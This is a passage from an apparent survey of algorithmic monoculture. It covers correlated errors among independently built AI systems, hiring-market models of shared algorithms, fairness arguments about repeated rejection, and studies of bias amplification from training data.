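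Dividing the observed rate of total failure by the expected rate gives 4.9 here. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed this ratio as a measure of how far systems concentrate their failures on the same people. A ratio of 1 is what we would expect if the systems failed independently. The ratio partly separates overlap from accuracy, but its maximum still depends on the error rates. The maximum was 8.2 for the speech services, but it would be 10,000 for three systems with 1% error rates. Comparing ratios between tasks can mislead if those limits aren't checked.

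### Hard cases are enough to correlate errors

Systems can have correlated errors even if they share nothing. Suppose that a system built at random, by whatever methods are in use, fails on case $x$ with probability $\theta(x)$. Two systems built independently of each other both fail on that case with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all cases gives the mean of $\theta^2$, which by the definition of variance is

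$$P(\text{both fail}) = (\text{mean of }\theta)^2 + \text{variance of }\theta$$

The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise the systems fail together more often than the baseline predicts. In this example a tenth of the cases are hard:

| | Share of cases | One system fails | Two systems both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard cases | 10% | 82% | 67.2% |
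| All cases | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

Each system has a 10% error rate, so two systems would both fail on 1% of cases if their errors were independent. Instead, they both fail on about 6.8%, because 82% of each system's failures are on hard cases, where the other system will probably fail too. The correlation between their errors is 0.64. Three such systems would all fail on 5.5% of cases, 55 times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent, even though they share no data, code or staff.

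This argument comes from research on reliable software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer follows the majority of their outputs. Engineers hoped the programs would fail independently, as worn-out hardware parts roughly do. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined $\theta(x)$ as the share of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on input $x$. They proved that failures are independent, averaged over the choice of programmers, only if $\theta$ is the same for practically every input. A low average error rate doesn't make failures independent, because $\theta$ can still vary from input to input.

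The variation can make voting much less useful. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail on fewer than one input in a billion, but in their model it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate. In the table's example, a vote among three systems fails 9.3% of the time, compared with 2.8% if failures were independent. Adding more voters raises the failure rate back towards 10%, because most of them are wrong on the hard cases.

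### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to use simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

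Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that, at those error rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

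In the preliminary analysis, all of the common faults involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or local habit doesn't explain the result well. Some parts of the problem seem to have been hard for everyone. When the researchers asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on every input that the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed such faults on a weak grasp of geometry, and didn't think the specification was ambiguous.

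Supporters of N-version programming objected that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities had used a process close to the one their critics recommended, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. They added that different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same unusual input. They claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they had tested, not that voting was useless.

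*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Coding agents from five companies or projects, running various models, produced 48 programs in Python, Rust or Pascal that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was again geometric. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger for a long, thin triangle. Programs in different languages and from different vendors made this mistake. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131.

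The geometry may simply be hard. But the models behind these agents probably learned from much of the same text, so they may also have picked up the same shortcut. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What separate builders may share

Training data is the most obvious thing that separately built models can share. Suppose the insurer and its competitor each train on 20 past applicants from group B, whose correct cut-off on the test is 40. With different samples, the insurer might set its cut-off at 44 and the competitor at 37. The insurer then wrongly rejects people who score from 40 to 44, the competitor wrongly advances people who score from 37 to 40, and no applicant is misjudged by both. If both instead buy the insurer's 20 records and fit them in the same way, both set the cut-off at 44 and wrongly reject the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues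 call the idea that shared components lead to shared errors the component-sharing hypothesis, and their experiments with shared training data supported it.

Training on different samples doesn't prevent shared mistakes if the labels have the same fault. Two hospitals that exchange nothing and train their models on entirely separate patients could still both underestimate group B's need for treatment if their doctors learned the same recording habits.

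A shared base model can limit every system built on it. Suppose a speech model converts "fifteen" and "fifty", spoken in a certain accent, into the same internal representation. A bank and a pharmacy that build voice systems using only that representation will both confuse the two words, however good their own data are. If they also retrain the base model, they may recover the difference. This may partly explain why Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found mixed results for shared base models, depending on how developers adapted them.

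Developers also train new models on the outputs of existing ones, which can cost less than hiring people to write labels. The older model's mistakes then become training labels for the newer one. Suppose the older model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and the newer one reproduces 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The newer model is then wrong on 18% of questions, and both are wrong on 9%, compared with 1.8% if their errors were independent.

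Models trained to predict the same target share its faults even if their training records differ. If several insurers measure performance by counting closed claims, and each gives the slower injury claims to employees from the same group, all of their models will underrate that group. Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, can have a similar effect. Each developer keeps the version that scores best, so a weakness that the benchmark doesn't cover can remain in every company's model.

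Finally, many models learn in similar ways. Gradient descent tends to pick up strong, simple patterns first, including spurious ones. Two models trained on different data can therefore learn the same shortcut if it works on both datasets, and both will fail on cases where it gives the wrong answer. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 language models on questions built around a misleading cue, such as whether to walk to a car wash, which would mean arriving without the car. The pairs with the most similar failures all came from a cluster of weaker models. This result is hard to interpret because the comparison uses raw rates of joint failure, and weak models fail together more often even when their errors are unrelated.

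### Do capable models converge?

Some researchers think that good models come to resemble each other internally, whoever builds them. A model converts each input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation, and treats inputs with similar lists as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

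Huh and colleagues mainly measured how similar two models were by finding the ten pictures with the closest representations to a given picture in each model, then counting how many appeared on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more of these neighbours in common with each other than weaker models did. The researchers also used Wikipedia pictures and their captions to compare vision models with language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbouring captions matched a vision model's neighbouring pictures.

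Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why separately built models might develop similar representations. First, each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that has to do many things. Second, larger models can represent more functions, which makes them more likely to reach the same best solution where smaller models would reach different approximations. Third, models tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger models, which would further narrow the range of solutions.

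If the hypothesis is right, better models should make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may overlap more. The overlap isn't guaranteed, because two models with identical representations can still use different cut-offs and so make different errors. Similar representations are therefore at most indirect evidence of shared errors.

The evidence for convergence is also in dispute. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a model's size can inflate the similarity scores. When representations contain many numbers and the test has few inputs, some measures give high scores to unrelated models. Depth can also inflate the scores, because researchers often compare every layer, or processing stage, of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304,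 so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's, then recalculated the scores to see what chance alone would produce. After the correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. Different models still placed the same inputs near each other, but not at similar distances.

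Even the agreement on neighbours depends on the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that it collapses on larger sets of inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the collapse to the test becoming stricter. The ten nearest pictures among a million are much closer together than the ten nearest among a thousand, so the models have to agree about finer distinctions. The paper also shows that Gröger and colleagues' correction for choosing the best layers can remove a trend, and concludes that whether overall structure converges is still an open question.

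*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that models could agree because they have learned the same spurious correlations rather than one underlying reality. That would be worse for anyone relying on several models, because the models would all go wrong wherever those correlations broke down.

### Why a correlation doesn't reveal its cause

Suppose an auditor finds that two screeners each fail on 10% of applicants and both fail on the same 6.8%, as in the table above. Perhaps a tenth of the résumés contain too little information for anyone to judge them well. Or perhaps both companies bought a dataset with almost no résumés like the ones their screeners fail on. Either could produce the same pattern of failures and the same correlation, 0.64. Training on other data might fix the failures if the dataset caused them, but not if the résumés contain too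 little information.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that fifteen models asked to estimate quantities tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. The paper notes that common training text, the questions themselves or errors in the answer key could each explain this. A check of the key flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the average error per question by only about 5%, so a faulty key wasn't the main cause, but the training text and the questions both remained possible explanations.

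One remedy is to compare systems on equally hard cases, but this requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come only from the models' errors. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out that one model's errors reflect both a question's difficulty and that model's own weaknesses. Using several models removes only the weaknesses they don't share. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), for example, rates a question as hard for one model if the other three models in the study all miss it. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but here it would count a flaw common to all the models as difficulty.

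Human judgments avoid this circularity, but the same cases aren't always hard for both people and models. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that people solved. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. Toups and colleagues keep the plain independence baseline because they think difficulty depends on the observer. They easily labelled some of the facial expressions that every commercial system they examined had misread.

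Sorting cases into broad classes helps a little in controlling for difficulty. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) analysed ordinary inputs separately from edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. Even on ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of pairs of AI-written programs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. But ordinary inputs also vary in difficulty, so part of that excess may have nothing to do with what the models share.

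Training experiments give stronger evidence. If researchers rebuild one of the systems with different data and it then fails on different cases, the original data were at least part of the cause. If it still fails on the same cases, those cases may be hard, or the systems may still share something the experiment didn't change, such as faulty labels.

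## What happens when many decision-makers rely on similar systems

Overlapping errors matter to employers as well as applicants, since firms that share a screener may hire weaker people overall. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single crop. Economists and philosophers have reached mixed conclusions about whether a shared algorithm is similarly dangerous. The answer depends largely on whether the number of jobs, loans or places is fixed.

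### A better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available, who always accepts. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm. The firms' own rankings err independently, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

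Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Let each wrongly ordered pair multiply a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a firm's own ranking and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a firm's own ranking. On average, the person a firm hires is worth:

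| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it and get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 each would have got if neither had used it.

The loss comes from the second hire. With the algorithm, the firm that chooses first gets a candidate worth 1.472 on average, up from 1.429 with its own ranking. But the firm that chooses second has to take the next candidate on the same list, who is worth 1.000 on average, no better than one picked at random. If both firms used their own rankings, the second firm would rank the two remaining candidates afresh and get 1.054 on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. It can hire the top two names on its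 list, or hire the first and rank the others afresh the next day, which in this model gives a better second hire.

They prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list must be better on average than the second person on that list. Second, the firm choosing second must do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking, because the competitor is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. If both conditions hold, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the firms' own rankings, that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. This is true however accurate their own rankings are. The ranking model in the example always meets the conditions, but some other models don't. In one standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.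 In another, simulated with 15 candidates, a firm did better using its competitor's ranking than using an equally accurate one of its own.

The loss is often small. In the example it is about 0.5%, and it occurs only if the algorithm's multiplier lies between about 0.45 and 0.468. Both firms gain from sharing a more accurate algorithm, and they won't both choose a less accurate one. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4%. They also show that when a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces, monoculture can turn an overall gain into an overall loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

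### The same number of jobs for different people

The two-firm model is of little use for studying applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many applicants, many firms and a fixed number of jobs. Every firm wants the applicants with the highest true value but sees only a score, equal to the true value plus a random error. Under monoculture all firms see the same score for each applicant, while under polyculture each firm's score has its own independent error. Each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above its cut-off, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cut-offs settle at the levels that exactly fill the jobs.

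Since the firms fill every job either way, the same number of people end up without one. In the earlier example, three companies all rejected the same two candidates, but each of the other eight could take only one job. Companies with places left to fill would lower their cut-offs and might then hire the two they had rejected.

Monoculture changes who is left out. In one market that Peng and Garg simulate, applicants' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, scoring errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. With a shared score, the cut-off is 0.5 and an applicant's chance of a job equals their true value. With 25 firms and independent errors, one high score out of 25 is enough to get a job, so the cut-off rises to about 0.96.

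| Applicant's true value | Gets a job: shared score | Gets a job: 25 independent scores | Gets first-choice job: shared score | Gets first-choice job: 25 independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 50% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 80% | almost 100% | 80% | 34% |

The highest of 25 errors is nearly always close to 0.5, the maximum. An applicant's best score is therefore close to their true value plus 0.5, so the best scores put people in nearly the right order even though each firm's scores are poor. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, polyculture approaches the best possible hiring, however inaccurate each firm is, as long as very large errors are rare enough. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* notes a later proof that when huge errors are more common, hiring becomes random with enough firms, because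 an applicant's best score then mostly reflects luck.

Applicants who get jobs do better under monoculture, because a score high enough for one firm is high enough for all, so they all get their first choice. Monoculture also removes the advantage of applying widely. Under polyculture, each extra application is another chance at a lucky score, which favours people who can afford to apply more often. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common App, a shared US college application system, where students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

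These results assume that all firms want the same people and that their screening errors are either identical or completely independent. Real errors fall somewhere in between, because even systems that share nothing tend to fail on the same hard cases. The model also assumes that the market resolves competition for the same candidates. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) instead models firms that all choose at the same moment whom to interview, then make an offer to everyone who passes. If all the firms interview the top scorers, they compete for the same few people and some fail to hire them. The outcome improves greatly when firms account for how their competitors will use the same scores.

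### When repeated rejection becomes a wrong

Someone who can't get a job may not care how good the average hire is. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) ask whether rejecting people for a silly reason wrongs them, as when a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They call such a decision arbitrary, meaning that it comes from a method that, on the available evidence, serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. They argue that a single employer's arbitrariness wrongs nobody, because employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. An employer does wrong applicants by rejecting them for their race or breaking a promise about how it will choose, but not because the decision is arbitrary.

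Creel and Hellman think that rejecting someone needs a justification once every employer or lender does it, because the person then loses many of their choices about how to live. An arbitrary system has no such justification, and even an accurate one may not have enough, since its only justification may be that it benefits the companies that use it. The wrong is more serious when the person loses more opportunities, or more important ones.

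The people affected may have something other than race or sex in common. Creel and Hellman imagine training data in which the few graduates of one college all happened to be terrible employees. A model could learn to reject that college's graduates, and if many firms used the model, those graduates would struggle to find work. The model might pass the usual fairness tests, which compare races or sexes rather than colleges. This could happen without a monopoly, but market concentration makes it more likely. In 2021, over a third of the Fortune 100 used the same screening company, HireVue.

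### Does monoculture exclude more people?

Raghavan, who developed the two-firm model with Kleinberg, has since defended monoculture against this objection. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, he and Brian Hedden consider fully automated hiring for a fixed number of jobs. If three candidates, A, B and C, apply to two firms that hire one person each, C has a one in three chance of being left jobless, whether the firms share an algorithm or use separate ones. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and C is last, and so jobless, in two of them. Separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and C is jobless in 12. In six of those pairs, the firm that hires first takes A and the other prefers B to C. In the other six, the first firm takes B and the other prefers A to C.

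C gets no job in 12 of the 36 pairs, although both firms rank C last in only 4 of them. In the other eight, at least one firm ranks C higher than last. The low chance that both algorithms rank C last therefore does not show that using two is safer.

This count treats every ranking as equally likely, so it leaves out bias. Suppose instead that two firms each hire one of four candidates, two from group A and two from group B. The chance that one of the groups gets neither job depends on how the algorithms behave:

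| How each algorithm ranks the candidates | One shared algorithm | Two independent algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33% | 33% |
| Puts both members of one group last, with the group chosen at random | 100% | 50% |
| Never puts both members of the same group last | 0% | 25% |

If bias is extreme, a shared algorithm always excludes a group, while two separate algorithms may be biased against different groups, so that the firms hire one person from each group. When bias is less than extreme, a shared algorithm never excludes a group, but two separate ones can, if both firms' top choices happen to come from the same group. Hedden and Raghavan make both points in general terms and conclude that none of these assumptions is obviously the most realistic.

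Separately built algorithms may also share a bias, for example because both firms chose the same faulty target. If both algorithms always rank group B last, group B gets neither job. Separate algorithms protect a group from extreme bias only when their biases differ. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm determines who is hired.

They also consider whether monoculture leaves the same people jobless year after year. Polyculture can do this too. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still out of work. With a shared algorithm, any change in who is ranked last changes who is left without a job.

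### Losing the job or never being considered

Part of this dispute is over what counts as a chance at a job. An unpublished paper by Creel, quoted by Hedden and Raghavan, defines it as a score that guarantees consideration by a human. On that view, a screener that rejects someone's résumé denies them a chance, whoever gets the job in the end. Hedden and Raghavan compare applicants to sports teams that miss the playoffs but still had a chance at the championship when the season began. They accept that getting through screening can bring confidence or interview practice, but think it is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

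When firms share a screening system, they can consider fewer people even if the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose 100 people apply to three firms that each interview 20 of them and hire one. If the firms share a screener, the same 20 people get all the interviews. If the firms' screeners choose independently, about 49 people get at least one interview.

Being interviewed helps the 29 extra people mainly because what a firm learns in an interview can change who gets the job. Some of the 29 are probably good applicants whose résumés look weak, and an interview may be their only chance to show it. Hedden and Raghavan's setting has no interviews, so it can't show this effect. They chose it as the most extreme form of monoculture, reasoning that if the extreme form is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. That doesn't follow if the harm comes from losing a second, independent judgement,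 because their setting has no human judgement to lose.

A fixed number of jobs also doesn't determine how many rejections are mistaken. In the market with 25 firms, half of the applicants go without work whether the firms share a score or use independent ones. But a shared score leaves a quarter of the better half jobless, compared with about 3% under independent scores, so monoculture makes systemic failure much more common in that market. Hedden and Raghavan treat this as an objection about accuracy and accept that it has some force. For a good applicant with no job, it is hard to separate from the objection about exclusion.

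Weaker applicants, by contrast, do better under the shared score. Someone with a true value of 0.4 has a 40% chance of a job under the shared score and no chance under 25 independent ones. The objection that monoculture rejects good applicants is therefore stronger than the objection that it denies some people any chance.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument also doesn't apply where one person's success takes nothing from anyone else. They give the example of film awards, since every jury can honour the same actor. Speech recognition is similar because a service that understands one customer can still understand the next, so if all services fail on the same accents, more people are left without one that understands them. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. They think lending resembles hiring, because banks have roughly fixed sums to lend. That seems less certain, since a bank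 that finds too few acceptable borrowers can put its money elsewhere.

### Randomising and combining decisions

Creel and Hellman propose making the decisions partly random. Several models are often equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and that ten models each make one mistake, rejecting a different one of the 10. If five employers all use the same model, one qualified person is rejected by all five. If each employer instead picks one of the ten models at random for each applicant, every qualified person has a 10% chance of rejection at each employer, and a 0.001% chance of rejection by all five. Each employer still makes one mistake on average, but this doesn't help anyone whom all the models reject.

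Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) go further in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, recommending lotteries in which people with stronger claims have better odds. Suppose ten grant programmes each fund 20% of the same applicants, who are all about equally deserving. If the programmes use the same ranking, 80% of applicants get nothing from any of them. If each holds its own lottery, 11% get nothing. This improvement depends on people being able to win several grants. If each person could hold only one, and the programmes spent all their money, both methods would leave out the same number of people. In simulations, Jain and colleagues found that the benefit also varies with how strong people's claims are, how closely the decisions agree and how many people are selected.

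Jain and colleagues rely on the philosopher John Broome's view that people with nearly equal claims should have nearly equal chances. Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced, because fairness might require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. They add that even if Broome is right, giving everyone some chance isn't always an improvement. If two people should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% is closer to that than giving them 50% each.

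Firms also can't rely on AI models to choose at random. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested models under a policy of sending about 1% of requests for review at random. One model, Sol, picked 17 of the 18 requests whose identification numbers were in the lowest 1% of the range, and none of the other 990. If two firms used such a model on requests with the same identification numbers, they would make the same "random" choices. When the researchers told the models not to use any part of the request, the models sent nothing for review. But when the request included a number from an outside random generator, four models followed it in 383 of 384 answers.

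Another remedy is to combine the firms' algorithms into one, which Hedden and Raghavan consider the best reply to the objection about accuracy. They concede that several independent algorithms provide more information than one algorithm of the same quality. But averaging the algorithms' scores reduces error. If 25 scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an average of all their scores hired the best people. Firms with separate scores did almost as well, and firms that shared a single ordinary score did worst.

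They found a similar pattern when firms learned from experience. A shared algorithm may rate a good candidate too low after a few poor early results, and then no firm finds out that the rating was wrong. Separate algorithms are less likely to all misjudge the same candidate. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms led to better hires than one ordinary shared algorithm, and a combined algorithm did better still.

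Combining algorithms would be difficult because competitors would have to pool their data or scores. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that collecting every hiring manager's opinion might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. They expect competition to help, since a firm can profit by finding good people other firms overlook. They cite a result that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach.

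That argument depends on firms acting on the incentive to differ, and AI agents may not do so. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues that used games rewarding players for choosing differently from one another. People began to do so, but language models kept making similar choices. In the paper's own simulation of a freight market, language models showed extreme agreement on the first day, and whether it lasted depended on the market's institutions, not the mix of models.

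### What different vendors can't fix

Creel and Hellman would like governments to stop any one company's algorithms from dominating hiring or lending. But they doubt that having more vendors, the most obvious remedy, would be enough, because different vendors may train on the same data. For example, they cite a finding that medical deep-learning models were trained disproportionately on patients from California, Massachusetts and New York.

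In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how independent models trained on a single dataset can be. They seek a method for producing $k$ accurate models, one for each firm, that rarely all fail the same person. They show that the answer depends on why the models fail.

One reason is that the data contain nobody like that person. Suppose a type of qualified applicant makes up a share $p$ of the population. The chance that a random sample of $N$ records includes none of them is

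$$(1-p)^{N}$$

If the share is 1 in 1,000, the chance that a dataset of 1,000 records contains no such cases is 37%. Every model trained on that data may then reject these applicants, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. The chance doesn't depend on the number of models, so adding vendors doesn't help. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and to 0.1% about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method needs a dataset that grows in proportion to $\log(1/\gamma)$ to bring the chance that all the models fail a given person down to $\gamma$.

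The other reason is chance within the training process. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting numbers, so two runs on the same data can give different models. If a person's rejection depends mostly on those choices, training again for each firm can help. Let $q$ be the chance that one model gets the person wrong. Let $\rho$ limit how often the answer for that person changes when the dataset changes but the random choices stay the same. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for at least a share $1-\sqrt{\rho}$ of datasets,

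$$P(\text{all } k \text{ models fail}) \le (2q+\sqrt{\rho})^k$$

With $q$ at 5% and $\rho$ at 1%, all five models fail the person at most 0.03% of the time. But the guarantee covers only 90% of possible datasets, and a company can't easily tell whether its dataset is one of them. Methods with a small $\rho$ also need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend giving each model its own part of the data in most cases.

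Dividing the data is also only a partial solution. If five firms split 5,000 records equally, the chance that none of them has a record of the rare type of applicant is 0.7%, the same as if one model were trained on all 5,000, but each firm's own chance of missing that type rises to 37%. Dividing the data can still help with other errors. Drawing on an earlier proof, Cohen and colleagues show that two models trained on separate halves can have a lower rate of joint failure than one model trained on all the data and used twice. This result assumes the labels are correct and some available rule fits them perfectly.

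Sharing a base model also makes joint failure more likely. Suppose one base model in ten fails on a certain accent, and a system fails on that accent if and only if its base model does. If five companies choose their base models independently, the chance that all five systems fail on the accent is 0.001%. If they all build on the same model, the chance is 10%.

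## Experiments that change the training data or the components models share

The 10% figure in the last example depends on the assumption that a system fails on an accent whenever its base model does. Researchers can test assumptions like this with training experiments, in which they change one factor and keep everything else the same. Training is expensive, so most of the models in these experiments are small. Some of the studies below instead compare a finished model with its training data, which gives weaker evidence about causes.

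### Predictions that exaggerate the data

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave an early demonstration that a model can exaggerate an imbalance in its training data. They used about 60,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 212 activities and with who was doing it. For each activity they calculated the share of men,

$$b = \frac{c(\text{activity, man})}{c(\text{activity, man}) + c(\text{activity, woman})}$$

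where $c$ counts photographs. They then compared this share with the share in a trained model's predictions for new photographs. Women did about two-thirds of the cooking in the training data and 84% of it in the predictions. Men did 40% of the serving in the training data and 12% in the predictions. On average the imbalance grew by 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities that were already at least 70% male or female. In a similar test on everyday objects, it grew by 3.6 points.

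The model predicted the activity and the person's sex together, so it could use one to predict the other. Suppose it can detect the cook's sex in half of the pictures and predicts "woman" in the rest. It will then label 83.5% of cooks as women (half of the actual 67%, plus 50%), even though predicting this way makes it more accurate.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification by adjusting the trained model's predictions, without changing the model itself. Their procedure labels every test picture and calculates the men's share for each activity. If that share is more than 5 percentage points away from the share in the training data, the procedure lowers the score of the overused combination of gender and activity and labels the pictures again. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the men's share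 rose only from 16% to 20%.

The correction had little downside partly because it only tries to match the imbalance in the training data, where men did a third of the cooking, rather than remove it. It also needs a large batch of cases at once, since a single picture has no ratio to correct. A recruiter who screens applications one at a time couldn't use it without some change.

### What the training data contain and what the models produce

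Zhao and colleagues worked with small labelled datasets. Modern image and language models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or trillions of words, and until recently few researchers could search that material to see how men and women appear in it.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the apparent sex and race of nearly 200 million people in a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. The classifiers labeled about 42% of the people as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. When a caption contained a crime-related word, the people pictured were about three times as likely as usual to be labeled Middle Eastern and about one and a half times as likely to be labeled Black.

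They then examined CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions used the word. They compared this share with how much more strongly CLIP linked the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A linear fit to these shares accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's output.

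The data predict fairly well which words lean towards women and which towards men, but this doesn't mean that the data cause about two-thirds of the bias. If a model made every occupation 10 points more male than the data did, the line would fit just as well, so the fit wouldn't reveal that kind of amplification. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who didn't look white.

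Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the gender skew in a language model's training text with the skew in its output. They used OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers published its training text, a collection called Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled up to 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Female words were more common for only 28 occupations. They then had OLMo 7B and two tuned versions of it complete sentences about each occupation, which produced over 3 million responses.

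In Dolma, the average occupation was 25 points away from an even split, or roughly 75% to 25%. In the texts from OLMo 7B, it was 35 points away, or 85% to 15%. The model seems to amplify the imbalance, but some of the increase could come from how the two were measured. Thaler and colleagues counted individual words in the corpus but whole responses in the output, and they discarded responses that mentioned both sexes.

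In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined when such associations appear. They tested more than 780 published checkpoints, which are copies of open models saved at intervals during training. They used two standard collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. One sentence in a pair might describe Italians as lazy and the other as diligent. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

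To compare the scores with the training text, they used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

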